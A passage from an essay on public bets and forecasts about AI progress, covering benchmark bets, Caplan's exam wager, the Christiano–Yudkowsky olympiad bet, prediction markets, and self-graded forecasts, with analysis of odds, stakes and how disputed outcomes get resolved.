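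The evidence is probably strongest for the video games. Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. But the benchmark's makers point out that its environments are closed and rule-bound, and "almost any new video game" covers many games that aren't. OpenAI's Lean proof for Yang–Mills theory suggests that converting 20 ordinary papers may be feasible too. The mismatch in its Navier–Stokes work shows why people would have to check each one.

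The Yang–Mills proof is also the obvious candidate for the discovery task. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the panel would first have to decide whether a proof can count as a scientific discovery. It would then have to decide whether a proof that builds on Balaban's methods is "paradigm-shifting". Witten's comments suggest that it may be a milestone but not paradigm-shifting.

Models do well on programming tests that allow some failures. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although about 30% of the tasks turned out to be faulty. Writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines is a much stricter requirement, and passing every test can't prove that a program has no bugs. On legal work, a manager at Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, praised Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement for spotting unsupported assumptions. That is weak evidence, because Harvey has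 a commercial interest and the remark wasn't about invented cases.

The film, novel and obituary tasks look within reach, since Marcus and Brundage chose them as things an ordinary adult might do. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 99% chance that AI would read a novel and answer questions about it reliably before 2030. But gleem doubts that most adults would find such tasks easy, so the panel would have to decide how many mistakes to forgive. Marcus wrote that if he were a judge and a film's ending was ambiguous, he would accept an answer that set out the considerations on each side. The books and screenplays are furthest from a pass, because the disputed Caine Prize story was short and nobody has established how much a machine contributed to it. A generous panel might therefore accept several tasks today, while a strict one could agree with Marcus that AI has passed none.

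### Betting on benchmark scores

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to leave much less to judges. In April 2022 they were responding to a post that gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these events would happen by a deadline:

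- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, counting only the first answer
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run for one model that used over $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
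- a robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably, nearly as fast as a person
- Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered even odds for a deadline of January 1, 2026, and asked for 3 to 1 in their favour for January 1, 2030. A commenter called Tomás B. accepted the earlier bet, putting up $500 against their $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the later one, putting up $1,500 against their $500.

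The terms cover most of what Marcus and Brundage left open. For the robot, only videos or reports that give the rate of malfunctions count, and the error rate must be below 1%. For Tesla, the terms require a document from the company, so if Tesla publishes nothing, the event doesn't count as having happened. The terms also exclude contaminated benchmark results. That rule is sensible, but a strict reader could use it to reject almost any model trained on the web.

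This bundle is very different because the takers need only two events out of seven. If each event had a 30% chance, independently of the others, the takers would have a 67% chance of winning, almost the same as Brundage with tasks at 80% each. They would have an even chance if each event's probability were only about 23%. Correlation would lower their chance of winning, from 67% to 30% if all seven events happened or failed together.

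Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both years before the deadlines and without needing a panel. About three years after the offer, a reader noted that the benchmark and mathematics events had all happened, while the robot and Tesla events had not. Barnett had written in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would probably lose unless something weird happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. He preferred to pay rather than wait to win on a technicality.

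The thresholds were easy to check but poorly chosen. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very hard. When he later read the problems, he estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation. APPS sometimes accepted programs that were wrong, and the computing threshold required only that the existing trend continue. He also realized that most human drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. He could have found out most of this in an afternoon before making the offer.

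Losing also changed Barnett's mind less than one might expect. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. One reader thought he should now accept that dangerous AI was only a few years away, but Barnett replied that war or regulation could hold back even very impressive software. He had picked benchmarks because people with rival theories of how AI would develop could all accept them as neutral. But if both sides expect high scores before AI transforms the world, high scores can't show which side is right.

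Bets on business figures have the same problem. In *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) chose criteria based on public revenue figures, such as Nvidia's data centre sales falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Marcus put his chance of losing at roughly 4%, mostly because one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil without a general crash.

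A broader criterion with an expert judge can also fail to test the intended claim. In March 2025 Litt gave Besiroglu 3 to 1 odds that AI would not, by 2030, write number theory papers on its own that Litt judged as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, before it had happened, because he expected it very soon. Litt had assumed that a model able to write one such paper could write any of them. But he found that models did excellent work in a small part of mathematics and made up for missing human skills with superhuman knowledge. He could have tested the broader claim by requiring papers on several topics that someone else chose, much as the amended proof task requires papers from different areas.

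## What odds and stakes do

Litt gave Besiroglu 3 to 1 odds, so he stood to lose three dollars for every dollar he could win. Such terms show how confident a bettor has to be for the bet to make sense. Somebody who risks $L$ to win $W$, and thinks she will win with probability $p$, has an expected gain of $pW-(1-p)L$. Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+W}$$

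To expect to break even, Litt had to be 75% sure of winning his bet. Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000, so he had to be about 91% sure that AI would manage eight of the ten tasks. Marcus, who took the other side of Brundage's bet, needed only a 9% chance of winning.

The break-even probability is a minimum, and a bettor's own estimate may be far above it. Remmelt and Marcus published their estimates for their bet of $5,000 against $25,000 on an AI market crash. The break-even probability was 16.7%, but Remmelt put the chance of a crash at about 25% and his opponent put it at about 4%. Nobody could have worked out either estimate from the odds. Gary Marcus and Brundage likewise warned readers not to infer Gary Marcus's beliefs from the odds of their bet.

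They did write that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence. But the 91% figure is only right if he cares about nothing but the money, and both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice instead of his own. Suppose both would have given the same sums to their own favourite charities anyway, and Brundage thinks Marcus's charity does 80% as much good per dollar as his. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning gains him $400.

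The ratio is still 10 to 1, so the break-even probability doesn't change. However, smaller sums are easier for other motives to outweigh. If making the bet has some value $B$ to a bettor whoever wins, perhaps as publicity or as proof that he stands by his forecasts, the formula becomes

$$p^* = \frac{L-B}{L+W}$$

If Brundage valued this benefit at $2,000, he would need to be only 45% sure, though still 82% sure with the full $20,000 at risk.

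### The professor's midterms

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, is known for betting on his opinions. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their economics students, so he gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. Matthew Barnett, who had offered the bet on benchmark scores a year earlier, thought a D was impressive and expected rapid improvement. Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, published the terms they agreed:

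- By January 30, 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice takes Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each.
- Caplan grades them as he would grade his students.
- If the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500.
- Barnett pays his $500 in advance, in January 2023.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept, who can replace the exam with an older one. If this happens to more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.
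- If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

About two months after the D, OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader gave it the same exam. It scored 73, equivalent to the fourth-highest mark in the class and well above the 60 needed for an A. Caplan suspected that the model had trained on his blog post about the exam, but knowledgeable friends assured him that it hadn't. He then tried an exam from a course he had never taught before. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that the model scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Since no earlier exams for that course existed, the model is very unlikely to have memorized the answers.

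In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he had been badly wrong, but he refused to concede because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He had expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam has an independent chance $a$ of an A, Barnett wins with probability

$$P(\text{5 or 6 As}) = 6a^5(1-a)+a^6$$

Barnett's chance of winning the bet is 11% if the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding on each exam, and 89% if it has a 90% chance. Caplan's figures therefore imply that he went from expecting about a nine in ten chance of winning to expecting about a one in ten chance. There was no sign by December 2026 that Caplan had formally conceded, although current models would very probably win the bet for Barnett. Caplan has little reason to concede quickly, since he already holds Barnett's money.

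Caplan has a reason to grade strictly too, but the marks don't suggest that he did. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave GPT-4 the same exam separately and graded it himself, trying to copy Caplan's style. He gave it 66, lower than Caplan's 73, although a high mark would have helped Barnett's side. They graded different sets of answers, but the two on the minimum wage were quite similar. Both predicted that inflation would lower the living standards of low-skilled workers and might create more jobs. Caplan gave 17 points out of 20, and Barnett gave 8.

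Honest graders can still be biased. On the new exam, Caplan took five points off an answer about universal basic income, partly because it didn't say that the real point of an experiment, in his view, is to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. One reader accused him of marking the model down for disagreeing with his politics. Five points made no difference to that grade, but they could decide a borderline exam. The appeal to Tabarrok gives Barnett some protection, especially since Tabarrok had taken the optimistic side before the bet began. Blind grading would be better, and Caplan could easily arrange it by having someone mix the AI's papers in with his students'.

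Caplan's reputation gives him a reason to grade unfairly and a reason to grade fairly. He had won 24 public bets in a row, and a first loss would end the streak. Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) drew forecasts from 34 people. But he has also spent years promoting bets as a test of honesty, so cheating Barnett would harm him far more than losing $500.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, relied on this reputation even more. He wins $5,000 from Caplan if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan alone decides whether either condition has "plausibly" come true, and *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* names backup adjudicators only in case one of them dies or becomes incapacitated. The word "plausibly" favours Karnofsky,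 but he cannot appeal if Caplan reads it narrowly.

### Waiting years for the money

If Barnett wins, he presumably gets his own $500 back along with Caplan's. If he had put the $500 in a fund that earned 7% a year, he would have about $750 by January 2029. To match that on average, he needs a 75% chance of collecting $1,000, rather than 50%. Caplan says the terms already allow for expected inflation, but the amounts are fixed, so unexpected inflation would make a win worth less to Barnett.

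Larger bets now deal with inflation explicitly. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others risk $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. All amounts rise with consumer prices. Neither side deposits money, so both can keep it invested, but they have to trust each other to pay.

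MacAskill's side breaks even with a 20% chance of winning. If they thought there was a one in five chance that the other side wouldn't pay after losing, they would need a 24% chance. The state of the economy matters more. After an explosion of growth, the winners might be much richer, so an extra dollar would mean less to them. If it meant half as much, they would need a 33% chance of winning, even if they were sure of getting paid.

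Long Bets, the site that hosts Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, avoids most of the risk of default by collecting the stakes at the start. A predictor pays $50 to register a prediction, then the predictor and a challenger each put up the same amount, at least $200, for at least two years. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity, because paying the winner would break US gambling law. The site invests the stakes cautiously, and half of any growth goes to the Long Now Foundation.

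The writer Gwern, who judged the image bet, argued in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that these rules make most bets a poor way to help a charity. He assumed that the site's fund earns 3% a year and that a stock market index fund earns 7%. For a bet lasting $t$ years, a bettor does better than by investing the stake and donating it later only if

$$2p \times 1.03^t > 1.07^t$$

| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed |
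|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% |
| 5 years | 60% |
| 10 years | 73% |
| 18 years | 99% |

In a longer bet, even someone certain of winning could raise more for charity by investing the stake instead. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet runs for 27 years. If each man put in half of the $20,000, the winner's charity would get about $44,000, but $10,000 in the index fund would grow to about $62,000 over the same period. The investor Warren Buffett avoided this problem in his million-dollar bet that an index fund would beat hedge funds. He didn't let Long Bets hold the money, which went into a government bond and later into shares of his own company.

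Gwern also criticized the rule that all bets must be at even odds. Suppose one person puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10% and another puts it at 40%. They disagree a lot, but both would bet against it at even odds, so they can't bet against each other on the site. Brundage couldn't have offered his 10 to 1 odds there either. By February 2017, almost 15 years after its launch, Long Bets had registered only 29 bets. Someone who mainly wants a public record may accept losing the interest, and people still discuss Kurzweil's bet after 24 years. But the small number of bets suggests that few people find this worthwhile.

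### Challenges and publicity

In 2022 Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the $500,000 challenge to Elon Musk alongside Kurzweil's bet, but Musk never replied. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed his prediction of AGI by 2029, and otherwise admit it was only a hunch.

His silence is weak evidence that he doubted AGI would arrive by 2029. To somebody with $200 billion, $500,000 is the same share of wealth as 25 cents is to somebody with $100,000, so the money would hardly have mattered. He would also have risked public embarrassment on tests his critics had chosen. And he could have believed AGI would arrive by then without accepting their definition. Marcus's post had nearly 10,000 views within a couple of hours, so the challengers benefited even without a bet.

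Other people have offered bets to get attention for an argument. The writer Freddie deBoer wrote in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that this was the only way to get anybody to take scepticism seriously any more. A reader of the economist Arnold Kling pointed out that the $5,000 stake might be trivial next to deBoer's and Alexander's stock market gains or losses, which would also depend on AI, and thought reputation was the main incentive.

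Publicity can also explain why someone accepts odds that otherwise make no sense. A reader of Caplan (2016) asked why somebody named Pearlstein had bet with Caplan when an anonymous prediction market offered far better odds on the same question. The reader answered that betting with Caplan has a value of its own, much as gamblers pay a casino for entertainment. If so, we can't infer a bettor's beliefs from such odds without knowing how much he values the attention.

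### Bets on the end of the world

Somebody who bets on human extinction can't collect if she is right, so in Caplan (2026), *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the optimist pays first. Caplan has given $250 to Greg Colburn, who will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan made the same arrangement in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity.

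This is effectively a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if everybody dies. Yudkowsky has to repay double the money after 12 years, which is about 6% interest a year above inflation. If he could earn 7% above inflation by investing the money, he would profit even if the world were certain to survive. We can therefore infer almost nothing from his bet about how likely he thinks extinction is.

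Colburn has less than four years, so his interest rate is at least 19%. If he could also earn 7%, he would need to put the chance of the world ending at roughly 34% to break even. Caplan argues that people who take AI doom seriously should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he has never met one who claims to. But somebody who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 20% would lose money on average by borrowing at Colburn's rate, so refusing to borrow doesn't show that they are insincere.

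### Does staking money make forecasts better?

Economists have often assumed that people forecast better when they risk their own money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this by comparing two prediction market sites on 208 American football games in autumn 2003. TradeSports used real money. NewsFutures used play money, which the users who had the most could spend on a few real prizes worth hundreds of dollars. The researchers treated the last price before noon on game day as each site's forecast, and also entered both sites in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people.

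| Forecast | Average probability given to the losing team | Contest rank after 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| TradeSports (real money) | 43.9% | 12th |
| NewsFutures (play money) | 43.6% | 11th |
| Average of the contestants' forecasts | 44.3% | 39th |

A lower probability for the losing team means a better forecast. The difference between the two markets was not statistically significant, though the test was sensitive enough to detect NewsFutures' lead of 0.7 points over the contestants' average. A large advantage for real money is therefore unlikely, at least for football.

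Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may cancel out. Real money encourages research, but it also gives more influence to people who happen to be rich. In a play-money market, people get rich only by forecasting well. Servan-Schreiber was chief executive of NewsFutures, so he had an interest in this result, but the prices and scores are easy to check.

The study is a limited guide to bets about AI. Football fans follow the news whether or not they bet, and they find out every week how well they did. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures, whereas most AI bets involve two people who wait years for one result. The play-money traders also competed for prizes and bragging rights, so the experiment didn't test forecasts with nothing at stake. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues looked at thousands of sports and film events and found that prediction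 markets did only slightly better than polls and statistical models. A stake may still make people word their claims more carefully, but neither study tested that.

### How much one outcome proves

How much a result should change our minds depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two sides gave it. Suppose that MacAskill's side gives explosive growth by 2033 a 40% chance, that Moll's side gives it 5%, and that an observer thinks each side equally likely to be right. If the growth happens, the observer should become 89% confident in MacAskill's side, because $0.40/(0.40+0.05)$ is 0.89. If it doesn't happen, she should become only 61% confident in Moll's side, because both sides thought explosive growth was unlikely.

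In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, made a bet with the economist Julian Simon about the price of metals. Ehrlich thought a growing population would make resources scarce, while Simon thought human ingenuity would keep them plentiful. Ehrlich picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they bet on the price of $200 worth of each. According to the Civitas Institute, the loser would pay the change in the total price after inflation. Ehrlich lost, and in October 1990 his wife, Anne, sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

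Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, worked out who would have won the bet in each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average return of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 25-year periods. The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for his side. Many writers have treated his loss as proof that scarcity isn't a serious problem.

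These figures show that Simon's win is weak evidence, but they don't show that Ehrlich was right. The 99 periods overlap heavily, and the data contain only about ten separate decades. If each decade were a coin toss, a given side would have a 38% chance of winning at least six of the ten. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a bet on the whole century. An average rise of 12.8% over ten years is also only about 1.2% a year, which is too small to be a crisis.

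Metal prices were a poor test of the larger disagreement, because business cycles, cartels and speculators affect them too. According to Environmental History's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, Ehrlich would have preferred an environmental measure. He and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a rematch, but the two sides couldn't agree on terms. Simon preferred measures of human welfare, and *Truth Serum* reports that he would have won on all of the ones he proposed except skin cancer. Each side wanted to bet on what its own theory predicted best, so another bet might not have settled the argument either.

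Even a clear win can depend on lucky timing. In 2008 Caplan bet the commentator Mark Steyn that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain left on January 31, 2020, and Caplan won by a month. In Econlib's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020), he admits that he got lucky but points out that Steyn had predicted the collapse of the whole union, which hadn't happened. If Britain had left five weeks earlier, Steyn would have won the bet even though his prediction was still wrong.

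A long record is better evidence than one result. By August 2020 Caplan had won 21 bets and lost none, and he argued in Econlib (2020) that a streak like that is almost all signal. If the bets had been coin tosses, his chance of winning them all would have been about one in two million. But a bettor can choose bets he is very likely to win. With a 95% chance in each, he would win 21 in a row about a third of the time. A reader of Caplan (2016) compared this to a basketball player whose shooting percentage is so high that he must be passing up shots he could make.

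Caplan thinks selection helps explain his record. He wrote in another Econlib (2020) post that most of the people who could beat him "neither know nor care that there's a race". His streak therefore shows that he is good at spotting other people's exaggerated claims, but not that he can forecast AI. The exam bet tests his AI forecasting more directly, because he gave Barnett even odds on something he thought had about a one in nine chance of happening.

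## Who decides, and what happens when the verdict is disputed

Caplan grades the exams in his own bet, though Barnett can appeal. Other bettors try to agree on the outcome, as Alexander and Vitor eventually did over the images, and go to a named adjudicator only if they can't. A prediction market has too many strangers on each side to negotiate, so it often relies on a number that a website publishes at a set time. Forecasters without an opponent usually grade themselves. All of these methods work when the result is obvious, but they can give different answers when it isn't.

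### A bet for bits

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, who get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looked for a question about AI on which their predictions differed, and found one in this contest. Christiano published their predictions in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%.

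They didn't bet money. The stake was "epistemic credit", meaning how much more an observer should trust one man than the other afterwards. Christiano measured it in bits, and each bit doubles the winner's weight relative to the loser's. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

$$\text{gold: } \log_2\frac{16}{8} = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{no gold: } \log_2\frac{92}{84} \approx 0.13$$

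An observer who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally at the start would give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight if an AI won a gold medal, but would give Christiano only 52% if none did. Christiano would have to win nearly eight such bets to make up for losing one. This is fair because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits by his own probability, and Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 by his. Neither would gain on average if the probability of a gold medal were about 12%.

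Yudkowsky could have raised the stakes by naming a higher probability. If he had said 33%, he would have gained about 2 bits from a gold medal and lost almost half a bit without one. Christiano invited him to name a higher number before the bet became final. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano counted "at least 16%" as exactly 16%.

One reader thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested multiplying it by 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed. He said that doubling makes sense when two complete theories of AI each produce a probability, but these numbers came from each man thinking for a few hours, so it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

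### Built before the olympiad

The bet had no adjudicator, and its two sides had different deadlines. Christiano's prediction was about an AI "built before the IMO", a condition he took from a public competition, the IMO Grand Challenge. The competition also required developers to release their AI openly before the first day of the IMO. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and predicted only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Solutions to the problems appear online soon after the contest in July, so an AI finished in November could have trained on them and might meet Yudkowsky's wording without having solved anything new.

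The site Manifold ran a market on the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, which would resolve to Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its creator promised in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to let them confer first, but would still choose Yes if they disagreed. A trader complained that this made the outcome depend on whether two people found the test fair, and that it favoured Yes. The rule did favour Yes. If each man had an even chance of accepting a doubtful result, and they decided independently, at least one would accept it 75% of the time. The rule also gave both men's word the same weight, although Christiano would be admitting a loss and Yudkowsky would be claiming a win.

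In early 2025 another trader wanted to give OpenAI's o3-mini the 2024 problems. If it earned a gold medal, he thought the two men should consider the bet settled, at least in spirit. Others objected that o3-mini did not exist before the 2024 contest. Christiano answered on Manifold that he would now judge only by the 2025 olympiad.

He later posted much more detailed criteria on Manifold, before anyone knew the 2025 results and while traders put the chance of Yes at 45%:

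- The company must have written the software, set up the computers and chosen its settings before the contest, and it must not adjust anything after seeing the problems.
- It can't make a hundred separate attempts and report the best, though one system may divide its computing power among a hundred approaches and pick an answer automatically.
- The AI has four and a half hours for each day's problems, and only fully correct solutions count.
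- The company may grade its own proofs, and Christiano will accept the grades if they look defensible.
- If the company makes its attempt within a week of the contest, he will give it the benefit of the doubt about later adjustments.

These rules covered most of what could go wrong with one company's attempt, but they did not limit the number of companies. Christiano pointed out that if a hundred tried, one success would be enough. He also wrote that it would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory because of an attempt late in 2025. The two would then have predicted different events. Christiano would have given that easier event a probability of about 10%, so by his scoring it would have earned Yudkowsky 0.7 bits instead of 1.

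On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-level score. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet. Google announced the same score two days later. The olympiad's graders had confirmed Google's result, whereas OpenAI had asked three former medallists to grade its proofs. According to a comment under Christiano's original post, he confirmed the result and the market resolved to Yes. The July scores met both deadlines, so nobody had to decide which one applied.

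Outsiders still had to trust that the companies hadn't adjusted their systems after seeing the problems. The creator of a stricter market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, had already considered this risk but couldn't find a rule that would prevent such cheating and still accept an honest result from a company's private system.

Christiano had also made a more specific prediction, giving less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually number six. He was right, but he got no credit for it because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that both companies' AIs solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. A gold medal was therefore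 a poor measure of progress that year, though it settled the bet clearly.

Traders on Polymarket, where people bet real money, seem to have expected the opposite verdict on the same contest. About $1 million was traded on *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a market on whether any AI would get a gold medal. The authorities named to decide the result were the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a separate prize competition. In the last recorded trades, a contract that paid a dollar for No cost 99.9 cents. Traders evidently expected that neither authority would recognize a winner, whatever Google and OpenAI had done. Someone who read only the question and bet on Yes would very probably have lost the money despite being right about the AI. Polymarket used the same wording and the same two authorities for 2026.

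### Reading a table at noon

Polymarket also runs markets that need almost no judgement. One of them, *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, also drew about $1 million of trades. The winner is the company with the highest-ranked model in Arena's table, which ranks models by visitors' votes, at noon Eastern Time on June 30, 2026. If two models have the same rank, the one with the higher score wins, counting any decimals that the table doesn't show. If the scores are also equal, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI.

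That market uses Arena's scores with style control, which corrects for length and formatting. A market for April 17, listed in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, used the scores without that correction. Ties would go to the model whose name came first alphabetically, so Claude Opus 4.6 would beat its "thinking" version because the shorter name sorts first. A tie-break only has to produce one winner by a rule that everybody knew beforehand, so it doesn't matter that alphabetical order has nothing to do with AI.

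Anybody can check the result within a minute, and no bettor can accuse a judge of bias. If Arena's site is down at noon, the market stays open until the table comes back, and if it never does, the market resolves using another source. The bet between Marcus and Brundage, with ten tasks and an unnamed panel, has no rules this definite.

However, "best" now means whatever Arena's table measures at that hour. Style control can move a model by about twenty places, so the two kinds of market could have different winners on the same day, from the same votes. The leader may also be first only because of errors in the scores. In the late-2026 table where 4 points separate the top two models, the chance that voters prefer the first is only about 76% if the errors in the two scores are independent, but a market would pay its backers in full.

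Traders are also betting on release dates. If a company launches a far better model on July 1, somebody who predicted its abilities perfectly can still lose a bet in the June market. A year of these markets would show which companies led the table and when, but we would learn very little from them about how much AI had improved, because some company is always first.

### Cotra grades her own forecasts

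Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, judged her own forecasts, with no opponent and no table to consult. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each harder one. One of the ten tasks was the visual novel described earlier. She scored all ten in August with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, and published the results on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

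| Task for an AI | Chance she gave | Her verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Play the video game Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours of practice | 20% | Not yet |
| Organize a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Organize a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not yet |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Very close |
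| Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet |
| Make a decent visual novel from one paragraph | 80% | Probably done |
| Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | 20% | Clearly not yet |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish | 20% | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

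The olympiad verdict was the easiest, because several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026. The mathematics paper was much harder to judge. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified the results. When Cotra announced that AI had beaten her forecast, several people replied that it still couldn't explain such research well enough to write the paper without help. Her forecast was about writing a publishable paper, so AI may not have beaten it as worded. But she judged that AI had beaten it in spirit, because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she wrote it.

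This reading made her own forecast look worse, because a 20% forecast has a squared error of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. That makes her verdict more believable than Alexander's early claim to have won the image bet, which relied on a lenient reading that favored him. Still, nobody else can check what she had in mind in January, and a forecaster who remembered differently could honestly reach the opposite verdict.

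The unclear cases also affect the overall result. Cotra's ten probabilities add up to five expected successes by December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive at a steady rate. By then only two had clearly happened, or five if the party, the visual novel and the paper count. She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, which is plausible for mathematics but hard to support from the clear cases alone.

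Her AI helpers were most useful when she asked them for evidence. Fable at first accepted that AI could make the four-minute video. When she asked Fable and Sol for the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Fable also thought an AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol thought the forecast had probably not come true yet, and she leaned towards Sol's view.

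Cotra entered her 2025 forecasts in a survey run by a team called Sage, which decided the outcomes. An outside grader removes the temptation to grade one's own forecasts generously. But according to Planned Obsolescence, most of those questions were about benchmarks, revenue and OpenAI's official risk categories, which an outsider can look up. A forecast about AI organizing parties would be harder for an outsider to grade, because nobody publishes an official list of such events.

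### How fast is AI 2027 coming true?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses progress on each numerical prediction as a multiple of the scenario's pace, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, the group estimated that real progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

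In the scenario, the takeover of programming and the rise to superintelligence begin 21 months after publication and end after 33. At 65% of that pace, they would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the group's own simple projection. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group projected mid-2028 to mid-2030.

However, the 65% depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project averaged within each category first so that those seven wouldn't dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, the simple projection would run from about May 2027 to July 2028, ending a year earlier than it does at 65%. The group has a sensible reason for averaging by category, since it is less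 uncertain about computing power than about what AI will be able to do with it. But it should have published the averaging rule with the scenario, so that nobody could suspect the results had influenced the rule.

One group's prediction got two grades because the graph the group shared in 2025, showing how long a programming task AI can complete, contained an error. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a trajectory from the group's actual model predicted. Bettors would therefore call the prediction badly wrong or almost exactly right, depending on whether they wanted to hold the group to its published graph or test its theory.

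Another grade was low partly because the AI Futures Project now thinks AI was speeding up AI research less in early 2025 than it had assumed when it wrote the scenario. Real progress therefore started from a lower point than the scenario assumed, and in replies to readers, the group acknowledged that this may make the grade unfairly harsh. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a figure of 17% for this speed-up mostly reflected the lower starting point, not slower growth.

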